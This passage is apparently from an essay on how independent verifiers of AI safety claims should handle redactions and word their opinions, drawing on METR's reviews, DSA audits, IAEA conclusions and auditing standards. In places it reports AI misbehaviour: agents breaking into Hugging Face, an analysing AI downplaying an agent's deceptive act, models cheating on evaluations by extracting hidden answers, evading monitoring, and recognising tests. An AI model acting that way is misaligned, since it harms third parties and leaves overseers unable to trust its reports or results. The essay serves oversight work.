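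METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a long redaction statement. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence behind them to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration.

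Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the withheld details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

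His reason is serious because publishing a method for faster AI research could contribute to the danger under study. It also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would help a competitor. METR's table lists the kinds of missing evidence, but a verdict on each redaction, like those in the March review, would have been more useful to readers.

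The redactions also did more harm here than they would have done to a simple count of successes, because another expert might have interpreted the withheld evidence differently. METR reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

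There is some evidence that Anthropic did not use its redaction rights to suppress bad news. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company with full control over the text would probably have preferred to remove that statement.

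For the Larkfield report, a redaction statement might read:

> Larkfield could cut confidential details from our review, but could not change our conclusions or this statement. It withheld the wording of a test, a security weakness, a training method and staff names. We agree with its reasons, but it could have published more about the training method. The security weakness affects our opinion, and readers who knew only the public text would probably think the risk is lower than we do. Larkfield also answered 12 questions in private. One answer, which we checked against the logs ourselves, led us to drop a significant concern about missing test runs. Larkfield's board and its regulator have our full review.

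### The terms of the OpenAI investigation

A developer can also keep information out of a report by limiting what the verifier may investigate. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reported on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI limited the investigation to activity between July 7 and 13 and to a list of seven questions. The plan allowed the investigators two days on OpenAI's premises. After gaps emerged in earlier versions of their report, OpenAI invited them back twice to review more data and run more experiments.

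The investigators could not run the main model involved, an unreleased one that by one critic's count accounted for about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either, because the company had deactivated, encrypted and restricted the model after the incident. The investigators had so little time and so many records that they relied heavily on AI to read them. They mostly used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. OpenAI covered the cost, roughly $400,000 at its public prices. The investigators disclosed one case in which the AI doing the analysis described an agent's deceptive and malicious act so mildly that the description was substantially misleading.

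These terms fell well short of what METR had asked for a month earlier. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. The aim was to establish what the agents did and what in their training had caused it. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that narrower investigations could give the public basic facts sooner.

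Critics objected most to the investigation's scope. The problem had begun before July 7 and continued after July 13, and the seven questions did not cover how it had arisen or whether it was part of a broader pattern. Some also objected to the word "independent", since OpenAI could redact the report and refuse to invite the same investigators next time. Several of these critics still praised the investigators' work and were glad to have more than the company's own account.

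The criticism of the scope seems right, because the report is good evidence about that week but much weaker evidence about the causes, which matter more for predicting whether something similar will happen again. Whether the investigators were independent is less clear. They disclosed their limits in detail, and OpenAI extended their access when the first visit proved inadequate. But if a developer chooses the questions, it may never need to redact anything. A redaction statement should therefore list any important question that the developer ruled out, as well as the passages it cut.

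### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets frontier AI developers redact the safety documents they have to publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

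Because the developer must keep the unredacted text, an investigator may later be able to compare the two versions. But the developer describes its own cuts, and this rule doesn't require an outsider to confirm that the description is fair or to report whether the missing text matters.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to commission yearly independent audits and publish the reports. Under Article 42(5), a company may remove information from the public version if publishing it might reveal confidential information, create significant security vulnerabilities, undermine public security or harm users. The company must then send the complete reports to the European Commission and the national regulator, with its reasons for the removals.

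In California, the public gets the reasons for redactions and the company keeps the full text, while in the EU, regulators get both. An AI developer could voluntarily publish its reasons and send the full text to a regulator. The verifier would still have to state whether the redactions are material, which neither rule requires.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies withhold more from the public. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office a full report on each model that could pose systemic risks. Where it is necessary for assessing or reducing those risks, they also publish a summary with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken the safeguards. Because the public version is a summary, it doesn't mark where something is missing, so readers can't tell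 a harmless simplification from an important omission.

Illinois SB 315 deals directly with audits and includes a duty to publish something from them. The usefulness of any such duty depends largely on whether the public gets the auditor's own words or the company's account of them.

### Who should write the public summary

Companies' announcements about rejected drugs offer a useful test. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter listing the problems. For many years it kept these letters confidential, so the public usually depended on what the company chose to announce. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015) compared the letters with the announcements, which was possible because Lurie worked at the FDA.

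The researchers examined all 61 applications that first received such a letter between August 2008 and June 2013. They divided the letters into 687 statements about what was wrong and found matching statements in the companies' press releases for 93 of them, or 14%. For 24 of the 61 drugs, the public learned none of the FDA's reasons from the company, which either issued no press release (11 cases) or issued one that matched nothing in the letter (13 cases).

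A low overall percentage is partly to be expected, since a press release is short and some of the 687 statements were probably minor. But the companies also left out serious matters, which lack of space can't explain. Of the 32 letters that called for a new clinical trial on safety or effectiveness, only 19 had a press release that mentioned it. Seven letters reported higher death rates among people who took the drug, and only one of the matching press releases included this.

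The study shows that when only the company describes a confidential judgement that went against it, its summary can leave out the deaths even if every sentence is true. The study does not show how AI developers would behave, particularly if a verifier was about to publish its own account.

Under one proposal, the company would write the summary and the auditor would attest that it is fair. This resembles financial reporting, in which managers prepare the accounts and an auditor gives an opinion on them. Because the company knows which details are sensitive, it can leave them out from the start, and the auditor has less confidential text to negotiate over. Anthropic and METR did this on a small scale in 2025, when Anthropic described in its own words some of what it had cut and METR reviewed the result.

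This works only if "fair" covers omissions as well as accuracy. If the auditor only confirms that each sentence is accurate, a company could leave out a failed test and still get the attestation. The auditor should instead start from its own confidential list of important findings and check that the summary includes each one with about the right emphasis. It also needs the right to publish a short statement if the company refuses to add something. Otherwise, it can only withhold its attestation, and readers may never learn why.

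Even with those protections, the auditor itself should write the conclusion, the reservations and the redaction statement, because the company has most reason to soften these parts. The company can reasonably write the description of its model and safeguards, and the auditor can attest to it. The company could still cut confidential details from the auditor's text, under the terms described above.

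The FDA eventually stopped relying on companies' accounts. In July 2025 it published more than 200 of its letters, with confidential commercial information redacted.

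## Choosing between fixed wording and narrative findings

A verifier that controls its own conclusion must still choose between a set phrase that every verifier repeats and an explanation, in its own words, of what it checked, found and doubted. The Larkfield opinion used a set phrase, describing the claim as "correct in all material respects". If 15 of the 20 successes had come in the last 100 runs and nobody at Larkfield knew why, the set phrase would still apply, but many readers would care more about that pattern than about the total.

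Fixed wording makes comparison easy. If thirty developers receive the same sentence and one receives a different one, even a reader who knows nothing about the tests can see that something is wrong. Fixed wording also gives the developer less to bargain over. A company reviewing a draft narrative can ask the verifier to change "serious doubts" to "some doubts", but it can't ask for a standard phrase to be softened in this way.

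Narrative findings can express degrees of doubt and give reasons, so another expert can disagree with a particular step. This matters more when the evidence is confidential, because readers may never see any other basis for the opinion. But narratives about two companies are hard to compare, and a series of small edits can soften a narrative without any single edit looking improper.

### The Digital Services Act's three grades

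The yearly audits of very large online platforms and search engines in the EU use a fixed scale. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each legal obligation, with reasonable assurance:

- *Positive:* the company complied.
- *Positive with comments:* the company complied, but the auditor has remarks on the benchmarks the company supplied, or recommends improvements that do not substantively affect the conclusion.
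- *Negative:* the company did not comply.

An auditor who can't reach any of these conclusions must explain why. The overall opinion then follows by rule. It is negative if any conclusion is negative, and positive only if the conclusion on every obligation is positive.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the results of the first two rounds of audits. KPMG also carries out some of them.

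| Result | 2024 (19 services) | 2025 (23 services) |
|---|---|---|
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Overall opinion: negative | 84% | 83% |

The shares for single obligations add up to 100%, so they appear to leave out cases in which the auditor reached no conclusion.

In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, although only 6% of the conclusions behind those opinions were negative. This happened because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If a company had 30 obligations and a 6% chance of failing each one independently, it would have about an 84% chance of failing at least one. Readers learn little about any one company from an overall opinion that is negative for most services.

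The conclusions on single obligations are much more useful. One obligation requires platforms to notify people promptly of decisions about reported content and to explain how to challenge them. According to KPMG, 43% of the 2025 reports had a negative conclusion on this obligation and 19% had a positive one with comments. A regulator can see from these figures that many platforms share the problem, which would take far longer to learn from 23 narrative reports.

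The middle grade, "positive with comments", covers too wide a range of findings. X's published response to its audit (2025) lists this grade for a duty concerning out-of-court disputes, for which the auditor recommended no measures. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that some first-round auditors had hinted at more serious problems, such as risk assessments that were too ad hoc, but that most had still given one of the two positive grades.

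Identical grades can also rest on different criteria, because each company supplies its own compliance benchmarks to its auditor. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts these benchmarks among the useful disclosures in the first reports. Readers need the benchmarks to understand what "positive" meant for a particular company. Albert argues that, without settled benchmarks, platforms largely define the standards for judging their own risk management.

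A change of auditor can also spoil comparisons over time. In the first round, FTI Consulting, which audited X, was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. FTI gave specific reasons in its narrative. For example, X had a policy of leaving more borderline posts up while limiting their spread, but treated this purely as a safeguard and did not assess whether it might also create risk.

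X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties and then hired a different auditor, BDO, which gave no conclusion where the Commission was already investigating. KPMG found no negative conclusions on individual obligations in X's second audit. A reader who compared only the grades might think X had fixed the problems.

X's auditor still gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of ongoing investigations, although the regulation provides for that only when at least one conclusion is negative. For the same reason, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. Fixed terms are much less useful for comparison if auditors apply them differently.

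A Commission official was more positive about the first round, telling MLex that auditors had worked "diligently" and that the exercise was largely a success. This is compatible with much of Albert's criticism, which concerns the open-ended duties on systemic risk. Auditors consistently gave positive conclusions on the narrower duty to keep the documents behind a risk assessment, which is fairly easy to check. FTI was again the exception, and reached no conclusion because it could not verify that X had kept the documents. Fixed grades seem to suit a claim such as "20 of 400 runs succeeded" much better than one such as "the risk is low".

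The third round, still incomplete at the start of December 2026, has an example of grades and narrative working well together. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. FTI rejected Pornhub's argument that checking every visitor's age would push people towards less safe sites. Readers can see from the repeated grade that the problem persists, and from the narrative what the two sides disagree about.

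### The IAEA's standard conclusions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its inspection data are confidential, so outsiders depend heavily on a yearly statement made up of standard sentences.

The IAEA's strongest conclusion is that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". It reached this conclusion for 2024 for 75 of the 137 countries that had both a comprehensive inspection agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. For another 61, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA could conclude only that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities, because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material. It reached the same weaker conclusion for 31 countries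 without the protocol. It drew no conclusion for three countries that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but had no inspection agreement in force.

In a finding, "all" means that the verifier has ruled out a secret programme, while "declared" means that it has only checked the country's own list. Diplomats know to look for this distinction, but a general reader would probably miss it. An AI verifier faces the same problem with "all the runs" and "the runs that the developer reported".

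Because the sentences stay the same from year to year, changes stand out. Morocco received the stronger conclusion for the first time for 2024. Iran's conclusion weakened after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025 and inspectors could not return to the damaged ones. According to Sada El-Balad's *مصير مجهول لليورانيوم*, the IAEA concluded in its next annual report that declared material at the undamaged sites remained in peaceful use, but drew no conclusion about material at the attacked sites.

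The IAEA (2026) had also warned Iran in a January letter that, without declarations and access, it could not conclude that there had been no diversion. Later that year, the agency wrote in a confidential report that it "is not able to conclude" this, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The statement is more serious than it sounds in everyday English, because the agency gives most countries a standard assurance every year. It is still not a finding that Iran diverted anything.

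A missing sentence can mislead readers who don't know why it is missing. In 2025, the IAEA also could not draw its stronger conclusion for Ukraine. According to a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, conditions outside Ukraine's control had stopped inspectors from verifying some material that Ukraine had previously declared, and the agency had found no sign of a proliferation concern. Without that explanation, a reader could easily suspect Ukraine of hiding something.

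Some standard conclusions also rest on weaker evidence than others. In a footnote to another document, the IAEA acknowledges that older agreements with some countries that have little nuclear material significantly affect its ability to reach a sound conclusion. One reason is that these agreements suspend the requirement for an initial report on all nuclear material.

Standard conclusions are easier to release because they reveal very little about how inspectors work. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, asked for the 2025 statement, its background and a summary to be made public.

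### METR's grades for each claim

METR combines the two forms in its reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports. It grades each major claim on its reasoning (*analytical rigor*), its evidence (*adequacy of information*) and how far METR agrees with it (*agreement*), then explains its disagreements in prose.

In its March 2026 review, METR grades rigor and information as "sufficient", "significant issue(s)" or "critical issue(s)". A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's key conclusion. A critical issue is severe enough that METR significantly disagrees with that conclusion.

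Adding up the grades in the two reviews gives this comparison:

| Grade | Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 (16 claims) | Opus 4.6, March 2026 (15 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Significant issue with rigor | 3 | 7 |
| Significant issue with information | 3 | 0 |
| Agree | 14 | 10 |
| Mostly agree | 2 | 4 |
| Uncertain | 0 | 1 |

The claims differ between the two reports, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that Anthropic explained its evidence better in 2026 while its reasoning left more questions open. This may be because it is harder to argue that a more capable model is safe. METR's headline agreement with Anthropic was almost the same both times, so anyone who read only the headlines would have missed the change.

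METR also changed one of its labels from "non-critical" in 2025 to "significant issue(s)" in 2026, with a similar definition. A reader comparing the two grids could think that the problems had become more serious when only the label had changed. A verifier that wants readers to compare its grades over time should keep the same labels or state clearly when it changes them.

METR agreed with the main claim about Opus 4.6 and considered the information sufficient, but found significant issues with the reasoning. These judgments are consistent because METR could base its agreement on evidence outside Anthropic's argument, such as the model's record in public use. A single grade would have hidden either the issues with the reasoning or METR's agreement with the claim.

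METR uses the prose to explain its one "uncertain" grade, which concerns the model's ability to hide misaligned goals. METR expected that the model could recognise some test scenarios as artificial, and it knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. While measuring how long a task the models could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. It warned that it had used different infrastructure for the two models and had not looked for cheating in exactly the same way. With these details, readers can judge how much weight to give the comparison, which they could not do from the grade alone.

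The prose is less helpful where METR agreed despite its doubts. Anthropic also claimed that limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning would make ambitious harm very difficult under its safeguards. METR agreed, but under that claim it listed only problems, including early results suggesting that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring when its written reasoning was turned off. METR thought Opus 4.6 could probably do this too. It didn't explain what outweighed these doubts, though one more sentence on each such claim would have been enough.

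### What readers took from longer audit reports

Financial auditing offers evidence on what happens when a standard report gains narrative. For decades, a clean audit report on a company's accounts was nearly all fixed wording. For *Perceptions and Misperceptions Regarding the Unqualified Auditor's Report* (2011), Gray, Turner and colleagues held focus groups with auditors, finance chiefs, bankers, analysts and private investors. People who used the accounts valued the audit but generally didn't read the whole report. They checked that the opinion was clean and looked at which firm had signed it. The groups also understood terms such as "reasonable assurance" and "material" differently.

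Regulators wanted reports to be more informative. From 2013, auditors of many large UK-listed companies had to describe the risks of misstatement that had most affected their work. International standards later added a similar section on "key audit matters", and US rules followed in 2019 with "critical audit matters". In both, the auditor describes the hardest parts of the audit without changing the opinion.

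UK investors seem to have learned little from expanded audit reports. In *Consequences of Adopting an Expanded Auditor's Report in the United Kingdom* (2018), Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues compared companies covered by the new rule with others that were not, before and after it took effect. They found no significant change in how investors reacted to the reports. In *Why Are Expanded Audit Reports Not Informative to Investors?*, Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson concluded that investors already knew about most of the risks from companies' earlier disclosures.

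Burke, Hoitash and colleagues found in *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters* (2023) that US companies changed the footnotes to their accounts that auditors had cited in the new sections. So the narrative can affect what a company discloses, even if investors learn little from the auditor's own text.

These studies mostly concern companies with clean opinions, and investors treat a modified opinion differently. The results also may not carry over well to AI. Investors in a large listed company have earnings calls, analysts' reports and years of accounts. Readers of an AI safety report have far fewer sources, so they could easily learn something new from a verifier's narrative.

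Narrative findings will give readers more evidence only if the verifier writes about what it learned from its access. Under US rules, auditors aren't generally expected to reveal information about a company that the company has not published, which probably helps explain why their narratives add so little. An AI verifier whose contract limits it to facts already in the developer's report would likewise give readers several more pages but hardly any more evidence.

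### How narrative turns into boilerplate

Narrative can also lose its value over time by turning into boilerplate that would fit almost any company. Verifiers have good reasons to write this way, because last year's wording has already passed legal review, clients tend to question new phrases, and vague sentences are hard to prove wrong.

Albert gives an example from the first round of platform audits. Platforms must assess risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress (KPMG), Booking.com (Deloitte) and Google Search (EY) all recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. By his account, none of them suggested that a particular feature should have been assessed before launch, which would have required deciding what counted as critical. The recommendation was reasonable, but it could have gone into almost any platform's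 report.

A verifier can repeat a comment without it becoming boilerplate. In its February 2026 review, METR made the same complaint about two passages in Anthropic's report: the reasoning was not spelled out, and the statement was not obviously true. METR quoted the sentence it meant each time, so Anthropic knew what to fix. Neither complaint appeared in METR's review of the revised report.

Rules can slow the drift towards standardised wording, but they don't stop it. The international standard on key audit matters advises auditors to relate each description to the company's own circumstances, to keep it from becoming too standardised. The EU's regulation goes further by requiring a recommendation and a timeframe specific to each obligation. An auditor that proposes specific measures must also explain how they would affect the conclusion. Even so, many of the first recommendations on systemic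 risk were vague. It is harder to require an auditor to take a definite position than to require a recommendation about a particular obligation.

A simple test of a finding is whether it would still be true in another company's report. "Larkfield should strengthen its testing procedures" would be true of nearly every developer. "Larkfield tested the model at only one budget" could be wrong, so someone has to check it before signing.

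### Putting a fixed conclusion first

The best arrangement for confidential AI evaluations is probably a fixed conclusion on each claim, followed by a short narrative wherever the verifier has a reservation. Suppose Larkfield makes a second claim, that its model would probably stay below the 10% threshold even with a much larger budget. The verifier might report:

> Claim 1: Larkfield-2 completed the task in 20 of 400 runs. Reasoning: sufficient. Information: sufficient. Conclusion: agree.
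>
> Claim 2: Larkfield-2 would probably stay below 10% with ten times the budget. Reasoning: significant issue. Information: sufficient. Conclusion: uncertain.
>
> Reservation on claim 2: Larkfield tested one larger budget, twice the original, and the model succeeded in 8 of 100 runs. We saw no evidence that its performance had levelled off. We would reconsider after 400 runs at ten times the budget.

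Readers can compare these grades with another developer's, and an expert can see exactly what the disagreement is about. The reservation reveals nothing about the hazardous task. It also includes what would change the verifier's mind, so readers can check later whether Larkfield did the extra runs.

The verifier should reach its overall conclusion by judgement rather than by combining the grades under a fixed rule. The platform audits show that such a rule can let a minor failure decide the overall opinion. When the verifier agrees with a claim despite a significant issue, it should explain why, which METR's review did not always do. A length limit on each reservation would also help, because the verifier would have to choose the doubts that matter and the developer would have less text to negotiate over, though some smaller doubts would go unpublished.

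Developers can still press for a softer report when verifiers use grades. They can't edit the standard phrases, but they may argue for a better grade or look for a verifier that interprets "sufficient" more generously. The EU requires auditors to write their reports without interference from the company and to attach their contract with the company, and AI verifiers could adopt both rules. They could also disclose any grade change made after the developer saw the draft and give the reason.

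This form will allow comparisons across the industry only if verifiers agree on what the grades mean. METR, Apollo and the others each use their own format, and even METR's labels changed between two reviews of the same company. Until they share definitions, each verifier should print its own beside the grades.

The focus groups suggest that many people will still read only the first line, so the most serious reservation should be in the same sentence as the overall conclusion. For Larkfield, that sentence might be "We agree that the model scored below the threshold in these tests, but we are uncertain whether it would still do so with a larger budget."

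## Deciding between a clean, qualified or adverse opinion and a disclaimer

A verifier that has a reservation about a claim must decide how much of the claim it can still support. "We agree except for one figure" and "we can't tell whether this is true" are both reservations, but readers should act on them very differently. Financial auditors choose between such statements under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*. The auditor asks whether the problem is an error or a lack of evidence, and then how far its effects spread:

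| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An error or gap is *material* if it could change what a reader would reasonably decide. If nothing material is wrong or missing, the opinion is clean. A qualified opinion supports the claim except for a stated matter, and an adverse opinion rejects the claim. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion because it lacks the evidence to form one.

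A problem is *pervasive* if its effects aren't confined to particular items, or if the items it affects could make up a substantial part of the accounts. A problem with a company's disclosure is also pervasive if that disclosure is fundamental to readers' understanding. Ireland's latest edition of the standard, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), keeps this definition.

The IAASB gives an example of each kind of error. One company values its unsold stock at what it paid, although the stock would now sell for less. The auditor can calculate the correction, and the rest of the accounts are still reliable, so the opinion is qualified. Another company leaves a whole subsidiary out of its group accounts. Including it would change many of the figures, and nobody has worked out by how much, so the opinion is adverse.

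### The 400 runs with different results

Larkfield claims 20 successes in 400 runs, below its threshold of 10%, or 40 successes. Here is how the rule applies if the verifier finds something else:

| What the verifier finds | Possible success rate over 400 runs | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 28 successes in 400 runs | 7% | Qualified |
| 56 successes in 400 runs | 14% | Adverse |
| 19 successes in 385 runs, with 15 logs missing | 4.8% to 8.5% | Qualified |
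| 12 successes in 250 runs, with 150 logs missing | 3% to 40.5% | Disclaimer, unless other evidence fills the gap |

With 28 successes, Larkfield's figure is wrong but its model is still below the threshold. Whether the error is material depends on the reader. It doesn't matter to a customer who only wants to know if the model passed, but it may matter to an insurer, because someone who can retry the task 20 times has about a 77% chance of at least one success, rather than 64%.

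The opinion also depends on how Larkfield words its claim. If Larkfield had claimed only that the model stayed below 10%, the claim would be true despite the miscount, and the opinion could be clean. If it had claimed only that there were 20 successes, the whole claim would be false and the opinion would be adverse. Larkfield and the verifier should therefore settle the wording before anyone recounts the runs. Otherwise, Larkfield could turn a qualified opinion into a clean one by dropping the count of successes from its claim.

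Larkfield could also correct the figure to 28 and receive a clean opinion. Readers would then get the right number, but they wouldn't learn that Larkfield's scoring had missed 8 of 28 real successes. Random mistakes would mostly have recorded failures as successes, because there were far more failures than successes. Eight mistakes that all lower the count suggest a systematic cause, such as software that doesn't recognise one way of completing the task. If Larkfield scored its other tests with the same software, those results may be wrong too, and the problem could be pervasive in its safety report. The verifier should find the cause before it accepts the correction.

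With 56 successes in 400 runs, the main point of the claim is clearly false, because the 95% interval for the model's success rate is about 10.9% to 17.7%, entirely above 10%. A count of 36 would be harder to judge, because the model would have succeeded in 9% of these runs but the interval would be about 6.6% to 12.2%. The verifier could confirm a claim about the 400 runs, but would need to add a reservation to a claim that the model's underlying success rate is below 10%.

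When logs are missing, the verifier can work out the highest possible total by counting each one as a success. If the verifier has found 19 successes and 15 logs are missing, the total can't exceed 34. That is still within the threshold, so only the exact count is in doubt. The verifier can then agree "except for the possible effects" of the missing logs. The IAASB uses this wording for opinions qualified because evidence is missing.

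With 150 logs missing, the claim fails if 28 or more of those runs succeeded. That would be a success rate of nearly 19%, about four times the rate in the logs the verifier saw. Whether this is plausible depends mostly on who chose the 250 logs. If the verifier drew them at random from a full set with 40 successes, the chance of finding 12 or fewer would be about 1 in 87,000. With a random sample, the verifier could therefore give a clean opinion on the threshold, although it couldn't confirm the exact count of 20. If Larkfield chose the logs, the calculation doesn't apply, because Larkfield may have held back the runs in which the model did well. The verifier should then disclaim.

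The verifier should first look for other evidence. Under the IAASB's standard, being unable to carry out one check doesn't count as a limitation if another check gives the auditor enough evidence. The verifier could repeat 150 runs on the same build of the model. The results would be good evidence of the model's success rate, but they couldn't establish what happened in the original runs, so Larkfield would have to restate its claim.

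The reason for a gap in the evidence doesn't change the type of opinion. The IAASB's examples of reasons include destroyed records, an auditor appointed too late to watch the stock count, and managers who won't let the auditor watch it. But if managers impose the limit, the auditor may have to reconsider the risk of fraud. The auditor must ask them to lift the limit and, if they refuse, take the matter to the board. If the gap could still have pervasive effects, under the standard the auditor should leave the engagement where practicable and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

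Larkfield might suggest that the verifier disclaim an opinion on the 400 runs but give a clean opinion on the 250 it saw. The IAASB forbids this within one report, because a clean opinion on a part would contradict the disclaimer on the whole. The rule makes sense here because Larkfield could advertise the clean opinion and omit the disclaimer. METR's practice of grading each claim in a safety report separately is easier to defend, since a report can be right about one danger and wrong about another.

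### How large an error has to be

Auditors can usually express an error in money. The IAASB requires them to state its effect on the accounts where practicable, for instance how far overvalued stock has inflated profit. Safety claims have no such common unit, and no settled standard for how large an error must be to matter.

METR's severity scale, based on whether an issue could change a report's key conclusion, is a workable substitute. A critical issue is roughly what an auditor would call material and pervasive, while a significant one is material but confined. But a key conclusion such as "the risk is very low" can still hold when much of the reasoning behind it is bad, so serious faults in the argument may never count as critical.

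The severity of an issue can also depend on evidence from outside the report. In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion on automated research largely because of such evidence. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that without this evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have classed some of the same issues in Anthropic's argument as critical if the answers weren't good enough.

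A verifier could avoid some of this difficulty by publishing its materiality rule before it sees the results. For Larkfield, the rule might be that an error is material if it changes the count by five or more, or moves it across the threshold. Five is arbitrary, but readers could object to it, and the verifier couldn't change it later to suit its client. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to be able to set their own metrics and criteria instead of only validating those the company chose.

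Under the IAASB's standard, an auditor can disclaim an opinion despite having enough evidence on each uncertainty separately, if the auditor can't tell how the uncertainties might combine. The standard describes such cases as extremely rare. They may be common in AI safety, because a conclusion about risk often depends on what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its developer monitors it, all of which are uncertain.

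METR faced something like this in its November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team disagreed on some points. METR still published its estimate of a twofold speed-up, and thezvi gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. When a verifier can honestly give a range, readers learn more from it than from a disclaimer.

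### Accurate numbers from an unsuitable test

Larkfield's count could be right even if its task is a poor proxy for the real danger. Financial auditing partly covers this problem, because an unsuitable accounting policy counts as a misstatement even if the company applies it correctly. AI evaluation has no equivalent of accounting standards, so verifiers often limit their opinion to the result and leave the test itself out of scope, as in the sample opinion on Larkfield.

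A clean opinion that covers only the count is acceptable if the verifier doesn't know whether the test is any good. If the verifier knows the test is bad, that opinion would be true but misleading. The verifier should then either include the test's suitability in its opinion or refuse to sign.

Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research relied on a test of this kind. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer show that it was safely below the danger level. In one test, the model made a program run 427 times faster, well above the threshold of 100 times, according to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay on LessWrong. Anthropic relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

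The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as less than 50%. All 16 could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, so an accurate count of their answers couldn't support the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%.

METR also found an ordinary misstatement in the same survey. Anthropic had counted one employee as answering no, although that employee never directly answered the question. Anthropic could fix this by changing a sentence, whereas such an edit could not have fixed the survey's answer options. METR dropped the issue from the version of its review that anticipated the change.

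METR had a similar problem with one of its own tests in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. As METR (2026) reported, the estimate depended heavily on how it treated these attempts:

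| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Publishing all three was much more informative than following its usual method and publishing 11.3 hours alone, which would have left most readers unaware of how fragile that number was.

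On the measurement alone, METR's opinion was close to a disclaimer. But METR still reached a conclusion about safety. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, or that the model had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The result resembles a qualified opinion, because one source of evidence had failed but others supported the conclusion.

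However, the other sources were not very strong. OpenAI supplied the scores, and a long-term trend is weak evidence against an unusual jump, which a good measurement might have caught. METR used suitably cautious wording and warned that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR said it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone after OpenAI's review.

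### When the model recognises the test

A verifier with every log may still lack the evidence it needs, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. This matters little for the claim that Larkfield's model succeeded in 20 of 400 runs, but it matters a great deal for a claim that a model has no harmful goals, since hiding such goals during tests would help the model achieve them.

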